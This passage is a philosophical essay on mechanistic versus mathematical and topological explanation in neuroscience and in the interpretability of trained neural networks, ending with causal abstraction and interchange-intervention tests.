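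These cells differ a lot in their molecular makeup. There are over 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels, and a single neuron typically has more than a dozen types of ion channel. Ross asks why neurons with such different parts begin to fire in the same way.

The answer starts from detailed models of the different neurons. Some quantities in these models change much faster than others, so a modeller can replace each fast quantity with the value it quickly settles at. This leaves two variables, one for the voltage and one for the cell's recovery after a pulse. In every class I neuron, the reduced state space contains a loop with a stable fixed point, which corresponds to rest, and an unstable one, which marks the threshold for firing. As the input current rises, the two fixed points approach each other, merge and disappear. The state then goes round the loop repeatedly, producing one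 pulse per lap.

In 1986, Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that one can transform all models with this transition into a single equation:

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is the neuron's position on the loop and r represents the input. Writing x for tan(θ/2) turns the equation into

dx/dt = x² + r

If r is negative, there are fixed points at −√(−r), which is rest, and at √(−r), which is the threshold. They meet when r reaches zero. If r is positive, there are no fixed points, and a full lap takes π/√r time units. The firing rate is therefore √r/π, which rises smoothly from zero, as Hodgkin observed in class I neurons. A lap takes about 31 time units at r = 0.01 and about 16 at r = 0.04.

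This equation fails 3M. The variable θ represents how far the whole neuron is through its cycle, not any channel or current, and r is a stimulus from outside the cell. Ross notes that Kaplan has described 3M as requiring only that at least one variable correspond to a component, but the equation does not meet even this requirement. She concedes that the equation alone might merely describe the neurons. She thinks the explanation consists of the equation and the steps that lead to it, because those steps show which differences between neurons do not affect how firing begins.

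Ross borrows the philosopher Robert Batterman's distinction between asking why something happens in one system and asking why it happens in many different systems. A list of the channels in a rat neuron helps explain what happens in that neuron, but it cannot explain what the neuron has in common with a crab neuron, which has different channels.

Kaplan and Craver rightly wrote that finding a similar pattern elsewhere does not explain the original phenomenon, but here the similarity is itself the phenomenon. A better reply for the mechanist is that the reduction begins with detailed models, which have variables for channels and currents, and that the theorem applies only to those with the right transition. Ross's explanation therefore draws on many mechanisms, although none of them appears in its final equation.

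The reduced equation for the two-unit memory has the same strengths and limits. It describes what the pair shares with a single self-exciting unit, but not which connection to cut to erase the bit. So Ross shows that a model can omit mechanistic detail, and for some questions must, but she does not show that the final equation would explain anything if nobody knew which cells reduce to it.

### Why a switch does not switch back

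Mechanists often say that understanding a mechanism means following its operation, either in one's head or with a computer simulation. Brigandt once held this view, but in *Explanation of Molecular Processes without Tracking Mechanism Operation* he argues that some explanations don't involve following a mechanism's operation. His examples use bifurcation analysis. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's fixed points as some quantity varies, such as the disappearance of the resting state in a class I neuron.

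One example is apoptosis, the process by which a damaged cell destroys itself. A cell that has started this process should not stop halfway, and it continues even if the signal that triggered it goes away.

A simple model shows how an analysis of fixed points can explain this. Let x be the amount of an active protein that promotes its own activation, and let S be the strength of the signal:

dx/dt = S + kx²/(1 + x²) − x

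Here k is the strength of the feedback, and the last term is the removal of the protein. With k = 1.8, the cell switches to a high level of x once S rises above about 0.154, and switches back when S falls below about 0.094. With k = 2.5, it switches on at about 0.105 but would switch back only if S fell to about −0.275. A signal cannot be negative, so the cell never switches back, and x is still 2 when the signal has gone completely.

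Stefan Legewie and colleagues found the same pattern in 2006 in a model of the proteins that control apoptosis. In their realistic version, the cell could return to its original state only if concentrations were negative, which is impossible. When they removed the feedback between two of the proteins, the cell could return.

A yeast cell needs to go through its division cycle without slipping backwards when conditions fluctuate, and then be able to begin the cycle again. In a model that Katherine Chen and colleagues published in 2000, a rise in one protein pushes the cell into the phase in which it copies its DNA, and the cell stays there after that protein has gone. A different protein later pushes it back to the start.

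Brigandt contrasts this with running simulations. Thomas Eissing and colleagues simulated apoptosis from several starting levels of the trigger, and in the runs that crossed a threshold, the output rose and stayed high. These runs showed what the system did, but in Brigandt's view they did not explain why the output would stay high after the trigger was withdrawn. Explaining that requires knowing which changes are possible for the system, including changes that never occur in any run.

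He is right that this differs from following a sequence of steps. But he also grants that the explanations rest on the mechanism's components and organisation, so the mechanist has little to rebut. In the simple model, k represents an activity of the protein, and the strength of that activity determines whether the switch is permanent. Legewie and colleagues removed a feedback connection and got a different answer. A good explanation can omit the order of events in a mechanism and still depend on its components and organisation.

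### The same computation in different circuits

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, starts from the proposal by Matteo Carandini and David Heeger that brains use certain standard computations over and over. The best known is normalisation, in which the response of each neuron is its own input divided by the pooled input of a group. In a simple form,

Rᵢ = Dᵢ/(σ + D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ)

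where D is the input to a neuron, R is its response and σ is a constant. With σ = 1 and inputs of 8 and 2, the responses are about 0.73 and 0.18. If both inputs become ten times stronger, the responses are about 0.79 and 0.20. They still stand in a ratio of four to one, and they have hardly grown.

Different circuits can carry out such a computation through different biophysical mechanisms. Chirimuuta concludes that examining these mechanisms adds little to the explanation, which lies in efficient coding. A neuron has a maximum firing rate, and normalisation lets it signal relative strength over a wide range of inputs without reaching that maximum. She compares this to explaining a biological trait by showing that it is optimal or that evolution favoured it.

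This argument goes further than Ross's or Brigandt's, because one could work out the benefits of normalisation without a model of any circuit. The benefits address why a brain would normalise at all, but someone who wants to know how a particular circuit divides one signal by another, or which drug would stop it, still has to study the circuit. For the benefits to explain why brains normalise, evolution or learning must also have favoured circuits that did so. That is a causal claim about the past and needs its own evidence, although it isn't a claim about the circuit's components.

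### Explaining by the pattern of connections

The case for topological explanation starts with Philippe Huneman, who argued in 2010 that it is an alternative to mechanistic explanation. According to Brigandt, Huneman argued this because topological explanations neither list specific activities nor describe a sequence of events.

Huneman's main example involves small-world networks, which Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz described in 1998. In a ring of 1,000 nodes, each joined by edges to its ten nearest neighbours, clustering is high: two nodes joined to the same node have a two-in-three chance of being joined to each other. But the average path between two nodes is about 50 steps. If the same number of edges is placed at random, the average path is only about three steps, but the clustering almost vanishes. Redirecting one in a hundred of the ring's edges to random nodes creates shortcuts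 that make the average path several times shorter, while the clustering falls by only about 3%. The result is a small-world network, with high clustering and short paths.

In *Topological Explanations*, Kostić sets out Huneman's example as an argument. Small-world networks are stable when they lose nodes at random. Ecosystems are small-world networks, with species as nodes. Therefore, ecosystems are stable when species die out at random. Huneman thinks that the mathematics constrains every mechanism an ecosystem could have, and so makes the outcome necessary in a stronger sense than the laws of physics do.

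Kostić agrees that some topological explanations are independent of mechanisms, but he rejects Huneman's account of them. It requires asking what would happen to an ecosystem if a theorem of graph theory were false, and it is hard to say what that would mean. Ecologists instead ask what would happen if the feeding relations among species were different. Huneman's argument can also be reversed. One can deduce from the same theorem and an ecosystem's instability that its species don't form a small-world network, but the instability hardly explains why they don't.

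Stability in a graph also differs from stability in an ecosystem. A graph is stable, roughly, if its remaining nodes stay connected. But a predator that loses its only prey will starve, even if edges still connect it to its parasites and its own predators. The conclusion about extinction therefore depends on what the edges represent.

Other cases fit Huneman's idea better. If a system has one variable, whose rate of change depends continuously on that variable, and two stable fixed points, it must have another fixed point between them. The variable falls just above the lower stable point and rises just below the upper one, so its rate of change must be zero somewhere in between. That point is a threshold between the two outcomes, and every system of this kind has one, whether it is made of proteins or transistors.

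This explains the existence of a threshold without describing a mechanism, because there would be a threshold whatever the mechanism, but it does not explain where the threshold is. In the model of the dying cell, the threshold is at x = 0.5 when k = 2.5 and there is no signal, and a different feedback strength would move it.

### Conditions for a topological explanation

Kostić proposes conditions that don't rely on necessity. One fact topologically explains another if:

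- a system has some topological property;
- that system, or another one, has the empirical property that we want to explain;
- if the topological property had been different, the empirical property would have been different too;
- the topological property answers the question that someone is asking.

The third condition is meant to separate explanation from description. The fourth allows for questions at different levels. For example, an offshore wind farm gives mussels a new place to live. One can ask how this affects the carbon that recycles through the mussels or recycling in the whole food web, and answering them requires different properties of the same graph.

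The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* is a small-world network, and some researchers cite this to explain why signals spread through it efficiently. If the worm's neurons formed a regular ring, signals would need many more steps. The researchers also claim that random wiring would be less efficient. This is less obvious because paths in a random graph are even shorter, so the claim holds only if clustering also helps signals spread.

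Kostić and Kareem Khalifa accept that this topological explanation is also mechanistic. They set four requirements for reading a graph as a description of a mechanism. Its nodes must stand for the mechanism's components or activities, and its edges for their interactions. The graph must specify the organisation that makes these responsible for the phenomenon, and the phenomenon must be at a higher level than the components. The worm's graph meets all four requirements, since its nodes are neurons, its edges are the contacts through which they signal, and efficient transfer is a property of the whole nervous system. Kostić and Khalifa claim only that some topological explanations fail at least one requirement.

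### A disputed case from the macaque cortex

Their main example comes from Yusuke Adachi and colleagues, who studied 39 areas of the macaque cortex. Neuroscientists call two areas functionally connected if their activity is correlated over time. Areas with no direct anatomical connection are often functionally connected. They may be linked through a third area that sends signals to both, relays signals from one to the other, or receives signals from both. Adachi and colleagues wanted to explain how much these indirect links contribute to functional connectivity.

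They generated thousands of random networks for comparison. Some had the same frequency of three-node motifs as the real cortex, and others matched it in other ways, such as clustering. The networks with matching motifs reproduced the contribution of indirect links much better. This suggests that the contribution depends on how often the motifs occur in the cortex as a whole.

Kostić and Khalifa accept that the nodes and edges here stand for real brain areas and connections, but they deny that the explanation is mechanistic, for three reasons. First, some of the counted motifs have no causal route to the indirectly linked pairs, yet Kostić and Khalifa claim that changing the number of those motifs would change the result. Second, some pairs are correlated although their only link is a shared target, and an effect cannot be responsible for its causes. Third, a property of the whole network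 explains the behaviour of areas inside it, whereas a mechanistic explanation would normally go from the parts to the whole.

The point about shared targets is weaker than it looks. If areas A and B both send signals to C, and nothing else connects them, their activity will be independent. If their activity is correlated, something else connects them. Signals from C might return to both through a fourth area, or both might receive the same input from outside the recorded network. Either would be a causal explanation, though it might involve too many connections for anyone to trace one by one.

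The claim about remote motifs has a similar problem. In a simulated network, an area's activity can depend only on its own inputs and noise, and on areas with a route to it, so adding a motif with no route to A or B does not change their correlation. The frequency of motifs can still predict the outcome across thousands of random networks, even though some motifs make no difference, perhaps because networks with more motifs also tend to have more of the routes that matter.

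The argument about levels is harder to answer. One could say that the total contribution of indirect links is itself a property of the whole cortex, but then one property of the whole explains another, and it is unclear what role the components play. The example shows that a global pattern can explain what no short list of local causes would. But the pattern consists of anatomical connections through which areas affect one another, so it is a poor example of an explanation that needs no mechanism.

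### What the nodes and edges stand for

In *The Explanatory Power of Network Models* (2016), Craver argued that whether a network model explains depends on the phenomenon to be explained, how the model applies to the system, and which kinds of relation count as explanatory. For example, a complete wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system is not yet an explanation, because nobody has said what it is supposed to explain.

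Craver mainly criticizes functional networks, whose edges are correlations. Their nodes are often cubes of brain tissue whose size depends on the scanner, or the places where someone attached electrodes. Craver compares such a network to a barometer, which predicts a storm without explaining it.

Kostić grants that this is true of most functional networks but thinks there are exceptions. Robert Helling and colleagues studied people with epilepsy and measured the average correlation between the signals at different electrodes. The average correlation fell in patients who responded well to their medication and rose in those who responded badly. Functional connectivity can vary while the anatomical connections stay the same, so Kostić suggests that excessive synchrony explains seizures by itself, whatever the neurons involved are doing.

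This doesn't yet follow by his own third condition, because other things in the brain can change while the anatomy stays fixed. A drug that makes neurons less excitable could reduce both the synchrony and the risk of seizures, just as a rise in air pressure changes both the barometer and the weather. Comparing patients who respond differently to a drug therefore doesn't show that the risk depends on synchrony. Showing that would require changing the synchrony without also changing the risk by another route.

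Zednik defends functional networks differently, as mechanism sketches. He argues that correlations carry some information about causes, and that a cube of tissue may roughly correspond to a working part. Even methods meant to detect causal influence in the brain often rely on statistics, for example by testing whether one area's past activity helps predict another's.

Zednik's example is schizophrenia. Patients show less synchrony between brain regions at high frequencies, and their functional networks are less small-world than those of healthy people. Katsunori Kitano and Tomoki Fukai found in simulations that small-world networks synchronise more readily than others, which suggests that the wiring causes the reduced synchrony. But Zednik also cites simulations by Toni Pérez and colleagues in which synchrony increased as networks became less small-world.

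This defence is too permissive. A barometer reading carries information about air pressure, so by the same standard it would be a sketch of a storm's mechanism. Zednik admits that his view is permissive and that the line between discovering a mechanism and describing it is blurred. It makes sense to call a functional network a sketch if that means it proposes which causes to look for, but researchers still have to find out whether those causes exist.

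### When a sketch is complete

Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, agree with Zednik that some topological explanations are mechanistic but reject his reasons, because they think his test for organisation is too broad. Suppose two separate networks can activate each other, so that changing the wiring of one alters the rhythm of the other and vice versa. Zednik's test would then count the wiring of the second network as part of the first one's mechanism, although it is only an outside influence.

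They also deny that topological terms are placeholders for details to be filled in later. Replacing the vague terms in a mechanism sketch with specific ones should improve it. But if decline in a group of patients depends on damage to highly connected brain regions, listing every connection in every patient would not improve the explanation, because the lists would all differ and would obscure what the patients have in common.

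They propose to judge completeness relative to a contrast, using an account that Krickel developed with Matej Kohár. Suppose we ask why a system does P rather than Q. We find the mechanism that produces P, then the possible mechanisms that would produce Q, and pick the one most similar to the actual mechanism. The complete explanation lists the differences between these two mechanisms that all the mechanisms for Q share. Sometimes the best description of these differences is topological.

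The network of 100 units, for example, keeps a bit because the weights coming into each unit add up to more than 1. In every uniform network of this kind that loses the bit, they add up to 1 or less. This explanation mentions no particular unit, and listing all 10,000 weights would add nothing to it. It also deals with the problem of levels in the macaque example, since a property of the whole can summarise what many different arrangements of parts have in common.

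Krickel and colleagues' own example is less convincing. Meichen Yu and colleagues recorded magnetic signals from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease and built a network for each person from 90 brain regions, with a separate layer for each of five frequency bands. The regions with the most connections across all layers in healthy people were the most disrupted in patients, and patients with greater disruption had lower cognitive scores. Krickel and colleagues present this as a complete mechanistic explanation of why only some patients have cognitive deficits, though they acknowledge that the findings are so far correlational. The edges within each layer represent synchronised rhythms, so Craver's objection to functional networks applies here as well. Even if the network describes the brain at the right level of abstraction for an explanation, the disruption may be an effect of the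 disease rather than a cause of the deficits.

The same account could probably cover Ross's neurons too. The kind of bifurcation a cell undergoes may be the relevant difference when it starts firing at a very low rate rather than jumping to a high one, and the mechanist could call this an abstract fact about mechanisms. Kostić and Khalifa object to a similar move, in which mechanists treat patterns of connection as "organisation" and then say that organisation can explain by itself. In their view, mechanists who do this are accepting non-mechanistic explanation but calling it mechanistic.

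The dispute is therefore only partly about how widely to apply the word "mechanistic". If biologists discovered that most of the contacts in the worm's wiring diagram carry no signals, the graph would still be a small-world network, but it would no longer explain how efficiently signals spread. The argument that a one-variable switch must have a threshold does not depend on what the switch is made of, so a similar discovery could not undermine it.

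## Whether a trained network has a mechanism apart from its mathematics

The dispute over 3M assumes that a mechanism and a model of it are two separate things. This is easy to accept for the worm *C. elegans*. Its neurons would signal to one another even if nobody had drawn their graph, and if the graph has a misplaced edge, the graph is wrong. But equations and a list of weights specify a trained network, so changing a weight in the list produces a different network rather than an inaccurate description of the original.

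So it is hard to see what the mechanism could be other than the mathematics itself. We could look for it in the computer that runs the network, in the roles the network's parts play, or in the trained weights and activations, treated as a system that researchers study much as biologists study an animal.

### The computer as the mechanism

When a network runs, charges move through a chip, and a moment later a word appears on a screen. A strict mechanist can say that the computer is the mechanism and that the network's equations describe it very incompletely.

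Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), explains why someone might argue that a network's mathematical description isn't a complete mechanistic explanation. Craver's standard requires a complete explanation to include every causally relevant part and activity, with no placeholders, and a list of layers and weights includes no physical parts. Filling this gap would require what the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski calls an instantiation blueprint, a specification of the physical machine that carries out the computation. Without one, the network's specification is at best a mechanism sketch. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver made the same point in 2011 about functional analyses in general, which describe what a system's parts do but leave out some of the structures that do it.

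Rabiza accepts the label "mechanism sketch" but thinks a sketch is often enough. His exceptions are cases where speed matters, such as a language model on a smartphone or a car whose processor is too slow for its image recognition. Rounding is another exception. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds 4 again, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, and different chips add numbers in different orders. The same weights and input can therefore give slightly different activations on two machines, and now and then a different word, which one can explain only by describing the hardware.

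By the mechanists' own test, though, the hardware is irrelevant to most of what researchers want to explain. A network that recognises curves on one chip will almost always recognise them on another. The same chip can also run a network that labels photographs and one that translates French, so the chip can't explain why they behave differently. What is stored in memory explains the difference, and the useful way to describe that is to list the weights. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw argue about the brain that filling the gaps in a sketch of a mechanism should improve it. Listing the transistors would not improve an account of how a network recognises a curve.

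It is also hard to match the network's parts to the computer's. Rabiza assumes that artificial neurons are "mathematical abstractions of certain components" of the hardware, though he grants that the issue needs more discussion. The assumption is right for some neuromorphic chips, which have a physical node for each unit. On an ordinary processor, the same multiplying circuits compute thousands of units in turn, and an activation is a number held in memory for a fraction of a second. Some quantities aren't stored even that long as a whole. Fast code for transformers computes the attention weights a block at a time and never stores the full table, so a researcher who wants to alter one of them usually has to run slower code.

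If the two-unit memory runs on a laptop, no lasting part of the laptop is unit 1. Breaking a multiplying circuit would probably disrupt both units and whatever else the laptop was doing, but it would not cut the connection from unit 1 to unit 2.

### Parts defined by what they do

Piccinini's account of computing systems doesn't require each part to be a separate piece of matter. He treats a computer as a functional mechanism, meaning a system with a purpose, whose components have functions that contribute to that purpose. A computing system's purpose is to manipulate what he calls vehicles, such as strings of digits, according to a rule that depends only on differences between the vehicles, whatever they are made of. A computer differs in this respect from a stomach, which has to dissolve actual food.

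Such a system still needs hardware with enough distinguishable states, or degrees of freedom. A device that stores one bit needs two states, and one that stores a weight in a common 16-bit format needs 65,536, which sixteen two-way switches provide. The device could be electronic, magnetic or mechanical, as long as it has these states and the machine can reliably tell them apart.

Rabiza applies this to deep networks. The components are the vectors of numbers that represent the input and the network's internal states, and the activities are the operations on those vectors. Training fixes the rule that turns inputs into outputs.

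Piccinini extends the idea to computers that nobody has built. The machine that Alan Turing described in 1936 has a tape divided into squares and a device that moves along it, reading and writing letters. The functions and organisation of these parts explain what the machine computes. Rabiza adds that a purely mathematical computing system relates to a real computer roughly as a triangle in geometry relates to a triangular object. Breaking such a system into parts, Rabiza says, gives an "elliptical" mechanistic explanation, one that leaves something out.

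The functional account leaves out change, which seems rather important. The angles of a geometric triangle add up to 180 degrees, but nothing happened to make them do so. Similarly, an unbuilt Turing machine never moves along its tape. Machamer and colleagues defined activities as producing changes, and nothing changes in a machine that exists only as a definition. The functional account is much more convincing for a running network.

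Even then, it isn't clear where the functions of the parts come from. A chip's designers decided what its adding circuit is for, but nobody did so for a particular unit in the fourth layer of a network. One could say that training gave the unit its function by keeping the changes that reduced error, much as natural selection gave hearts theirs. But what reduces error in training may not be what anyone wants from the network.

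Kästner and Crook (2024) discuss a good example in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, although they use it for another purpose. CLIP is an image model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported that CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if it had a label with the word "phone" stuck on it. Inside the network, they found units that respond both to images and to written words. To a user, this misclassification is a malfunction, but CLIP may be doing what it was trained to do, since words in a picture are often a good clue to its caption. On the functional account, we have to choose between the user's purpose and the training objective before we can say what the units are for. But the causal explanation is the same whichever we choose. The written word activates the units, and they make the answer "phone"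 more likely.

Piccinini's account is most useful here for the weaker claim that anything playing a certain causal role can be a component, even if it has no fixed place in the hardware. This claim doesn't require the component to have a purpose.

### The trained network as the thing under study

Kästner and Crook argue that once AI systems become complex enough, people should study them as they study biological organisms, rather than merely as technical artefacts. Programmers don't specify what the components of a network will end up doing, so researchers have to discover this learned structure by taking the network apart and experimenting on it. On this view, the weights and activations correspond to the organism, and a circuit diagram or a state space is a description of them that may be wrong.

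Their main case is the work of Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team sorted the units in the first five convolutional layers into families by what they responded to, such as lines, colour contrasts or curves, and traced the connections from the curve-detecting units back to the input. Units that detect simple oriented patterns feed units for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. To test whether the detectors had instead learned a few particular curved objects, the team used artificial images, and the units kept responding to curves whatever the curves' fill or colour. The team also set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same scheme, and its curve detectors responded to the same images in much the same way.

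Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. The similar responses show that the scheme is enough to detect curves, but they don't by themselves show that InceptionV1 uses it, because different mechanisms can give the same responses. Most of the support for the claim that InceptionV1 uses the scheme comes from the connections the team had traced.

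Williams and colleagues also hold that mechanistic interpretability seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. They add that mechanisms contain other mechanisms, and that no level is the only mechanistic one. This partly reconciles their view with the strict mechanist's. The arithmetic on the chip can be the mechanism by which a unit gets its activation, just as the opening of channels is part of the mechanism by which a nerve cell fires. The comparison is imperfect because a cell's channels belong to that cell, while a chip's circuits serve every unit.

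*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) turns this outlook into a definition, under which an explanation of a neural network belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation explains the network itself. For a language model, that means explaining the probabilities it assigns to possible next pieces of text. A chatbot's rule for choosing among those pieces, and any search engine or other tools it uses, belong to the larger system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the restriction to the network as an accident of the field's history, since researchers could look for causal mechanisms in the larger system too.

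An explanation is *ontic* if the things it mentions exist. Suppose someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation gives causes in the right order, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with those that only make something easier to understand or predict. They suggest that the second kind includes Vikrant Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, in which a network suddenly starts doing well on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. The account relies on a hypothesised measure of how efficient different circuits are.

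*Causal-mechanistic* means that the explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" states a real fact but gives no steps. This requirement also rules out explanations that cite only a correlation, a general law or a purpose.

An explanation is *falsifiable* if some possible result would count against it. The curve-detector hypothesis is falsifiable because the units could have failed to respond to the artificial curves.

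The ontic clause is hard to apply to networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define ontic explanations as consisting of "real, physical entities", but they describe networks as formal objects, inherently abstract and not physical. If both statements are right, nothing in a network can appear in an ontic explanation. To defend the reality of features, they adapt Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. That may be a good reason to believe in features that let researchers predict and change what a network does, but it wouldn't show that those features are physical.

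The difficulty affects everyone who treats the network as the system under study. Abstract objects don't cause anything. If one changes a number in an equation, the result is a different equation, and nothing has happened to the old one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call a network a function from inputs to outputs, which can't be the whole story. Consider two small networks:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

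y = 2 max(0, x) − x

Both networks compute the absolute value of x, so they are the same function. But if x is 3 and we delete the unit that computes max(0, x), the first network's output falls from 3 to 0 and the second's falls from 3 to −3. A researcher who wants to know what this unit does is studying a particular way of computing the function.

Researchers intervene on a running network, in which earlier activations cause later ones. The computer calculates the third layer's activations from the second layer's, so overwriting a number in the second layer changes what comes afterwards. The calculation follows the equations because engineers wrote software to follow them, but this doesn't mean the network has no mechanism, since a watch is also built from a drawing and has one.

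So the organism view is right about what to study, but it needs two claims from rival views. There are no causes unless something physical runs the network, and the network's parts must be identified by their roles because their locations on the chip don't identify them. Given these claims, a trained network does have a mechanism apart from the circuits, graphs and state spaces that people use to describe it.

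### What an exact specification leaves unexplained

If the running network counts as a mechanism, its full specification almost trivially meets Kaplan and Craver's 3M requirement, which was meant to be hard to satisfy. Each variable in the specification corresponds to an activation, and each weight to the influence of one activation on another, because the software computes exactly those things.

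The file explains very little, as with Beer's equations for his simulated creature. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 has about 50,000 parameters, and one can read them all without noticing that they detect curves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly and can move any atom at will. They also note that interpretability researchers make observations in order to understand some mathematics, whereas natural scientists use mathematics to describe what they observe. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) take the similar view that researchers can record every weight and activation as a network learns, so the obstacle to understanding training is complexity rather than hidden information.

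3M is again hard to satisfy when the description is coarser. Suppose someone replaces the 50,000 parameters with a few variables, such as "there is a line here" and "there is a curve here", and claims that the second depends on the first. 3M requires each variable to correspond to something in the network, and the dependence to correspond to a causal relation. Either correspondence might not hold. The argument about trained networks is therefore mostly about which coarser descriptions are true.

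Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a standard for this. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts for each layer match the network's own. Each of the two absolute-value networks is a behaviourally faithful account of the other, but not an explanatorily faithful one.

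A perfect copy of the network would fully meet this standard but explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can answer this objection because they also think a good explanation compresses what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. A zip file, for example, is compressed but doesn't help a reader understand its contents. How much an explanation should compress depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to guarantee that a network is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour.

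An explanation that matches a network's activations can also miss its causal structure, as it would for the two-unit memory and its rival on the line x₁ = −x₂. Elsewhere in their paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the explanation's causal structure to match the network's at every stage. This requirement is better than matching activations alone, and causal abstraction is an attempt to make it precise.

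### What researchers mean by "mechanistic"

Researchers who call their work mechanistic don't always have causal structure in mind. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word:

- research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms;
- any research that describes a network's internals, including its weights or activations;
- any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community;
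- any research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models.

Only the first two are about method. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the third describes who wrote a paper rather than what they did.

The term's history explains some of this. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles, including the work on curve detectors, that he and his colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020 and 2021. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer and which many researchers had come to distrust. Several of the team then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. In 2021 they defined their aim as reverse engineering, similar to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Other researchers had been examining the insides of language models since about 2016, with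 similar aims and often similar methods. The two groups had little contact, so the term came to mark a community as well as an approach. Some of the older group have since adopted it, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it as not yet widely adopted in academia.

Even the strictest of the four uses of "mechanism" differs from what philosophers mean by the word. In a causal model, a mechanism is a function that turns the values of some variables into the values of others. By that definition, every line of a network's specification is a mechanism, so the mechanism is not separate from the mathematics. Philosophers also require a mechanism to have components and an organisation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is closer to the philosophers' definition. It defines a mechanism as the organisation of activations, units of representation or transformations that together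 produce a behaviour, and treats a circuit as one way to describe it.

Some researchers want a stricter definition, under which a mechanistic explanation must trace the whole causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early work in the field, including the work on induction heads. These are attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting "B" after "ABABA". To meet the stricter definition, the work would also have to explain how the model recognises that the text repeats, and how it gets from attending to the earlier letters to predicting "B". The causal-mechanistic clause in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition seems to exclude the same work, since it allows no gaps.

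Excluding this work seems too harsh, and the older vocabulary describes it better. An account of induction heads alone is a mechanism sketch of how the model predicts "B". Whether an explanation has gaps also depends on the phenomenon being explained. The account of InceptionV1 covers the network from the input as far as the curve detectors. It may fully explain why those units respond to curves, but it only begins to explain why the network labels a photograph "bicycle".

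Simon and colleagues give their proposed theory a similar name, "learning mechanics", but they take it from physics. Their theory deals mainly with how networks change during training and with coarse statistics, and they expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability as physics complements biology. Interpretability researchers use "mechanistic" in several ways, so they can apply it both to a paper that finds a direction in activation space correlated with angry reviews and to one that cuts a connection and records what changes. The correlation alone doesn't show that the network uses that direction for anything.

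## How to test whether a formal description matches a network's causal structure

To find out whether a network uses a direction in its activation space, researchers have to change the activity along that direction and check whether the output changes as their description predicts. Causal abstraction makes this check precise. It relates a detailed causal model, here the network, to a simpler one, here an algorithm the network might be carrying out. The relation holds if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

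Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined several versions of causal abstraction in 2019. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied one of them, constructive abstraction, to trained networks. Constructive abstraction requires an alignment, which sorts the network's activations into non-overlapping groups. Each variable in the algorithm gets its own group and a rule for computing the variable's value from the group's activations. One more group can hold the activations that the algorithm leaves out. The definition in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also requires every value of a variable to correspond to at least one state of its group.

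This test is a precise form of Kaplan and Craver's 3M, replacing clause (a) with the alignment and clause (b) with agreement under intervention. If every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, nearly everything influences everything in later layers, but the test allows the algorithm to leave out influences that don't change the results of the interventions.

### Swapping a number between two runs

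Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. They hypothesize that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The simplest such network has two hidden units, one holding a + b and the other c, and outputs their sum.

Given (1, 2, 3), both units hold 3 and the output is 6. Given (4, 5, 6), unit 1 holds 9, unit 2 holds 6 and the output is 15. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on the first input, called the base, but overwrites unit 1 with the value it had on the second input, called the source. Unit 1 now holds 9 while unit 2 still holds 3, so the output is 12. The same swap in the algorithm changes S from 3 to 9, so the algorithm also outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

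For the algorithm to be a constructive abstraction of the network, the two must agree for every base (a, b, c) and every source (a′, b′, c′). After the swap, the network must always output

a′ + b′ + c

The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs. The pair above would be a poor test by itself. Suppose that unit 1 holds b + c and unit 2 holds a. The swap then puts 11 into unit 1 and leaves 1 in unit 2, so the output is again 12, as the hypothesis predicts. This happens because each number in the source is three more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them adds six. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the hypothesis still predicts 12, but this network outputs 15.

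*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines interchange-intervention accuracy as the proportion of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. The network that keeps b + c in unit 1 scores 6.7% over the million pairs, because it agrees with the algorithm only when a − c equals a′ − c′. A network whose unit 1 had no effect on the output would also score 6.7%, because it would agree with the algorithm only when a + b equals a′ + b′. In a task with two possible answers, a useless alignment can score about 50%, so an accuracy means little unless we know what a wrong alignment would score.

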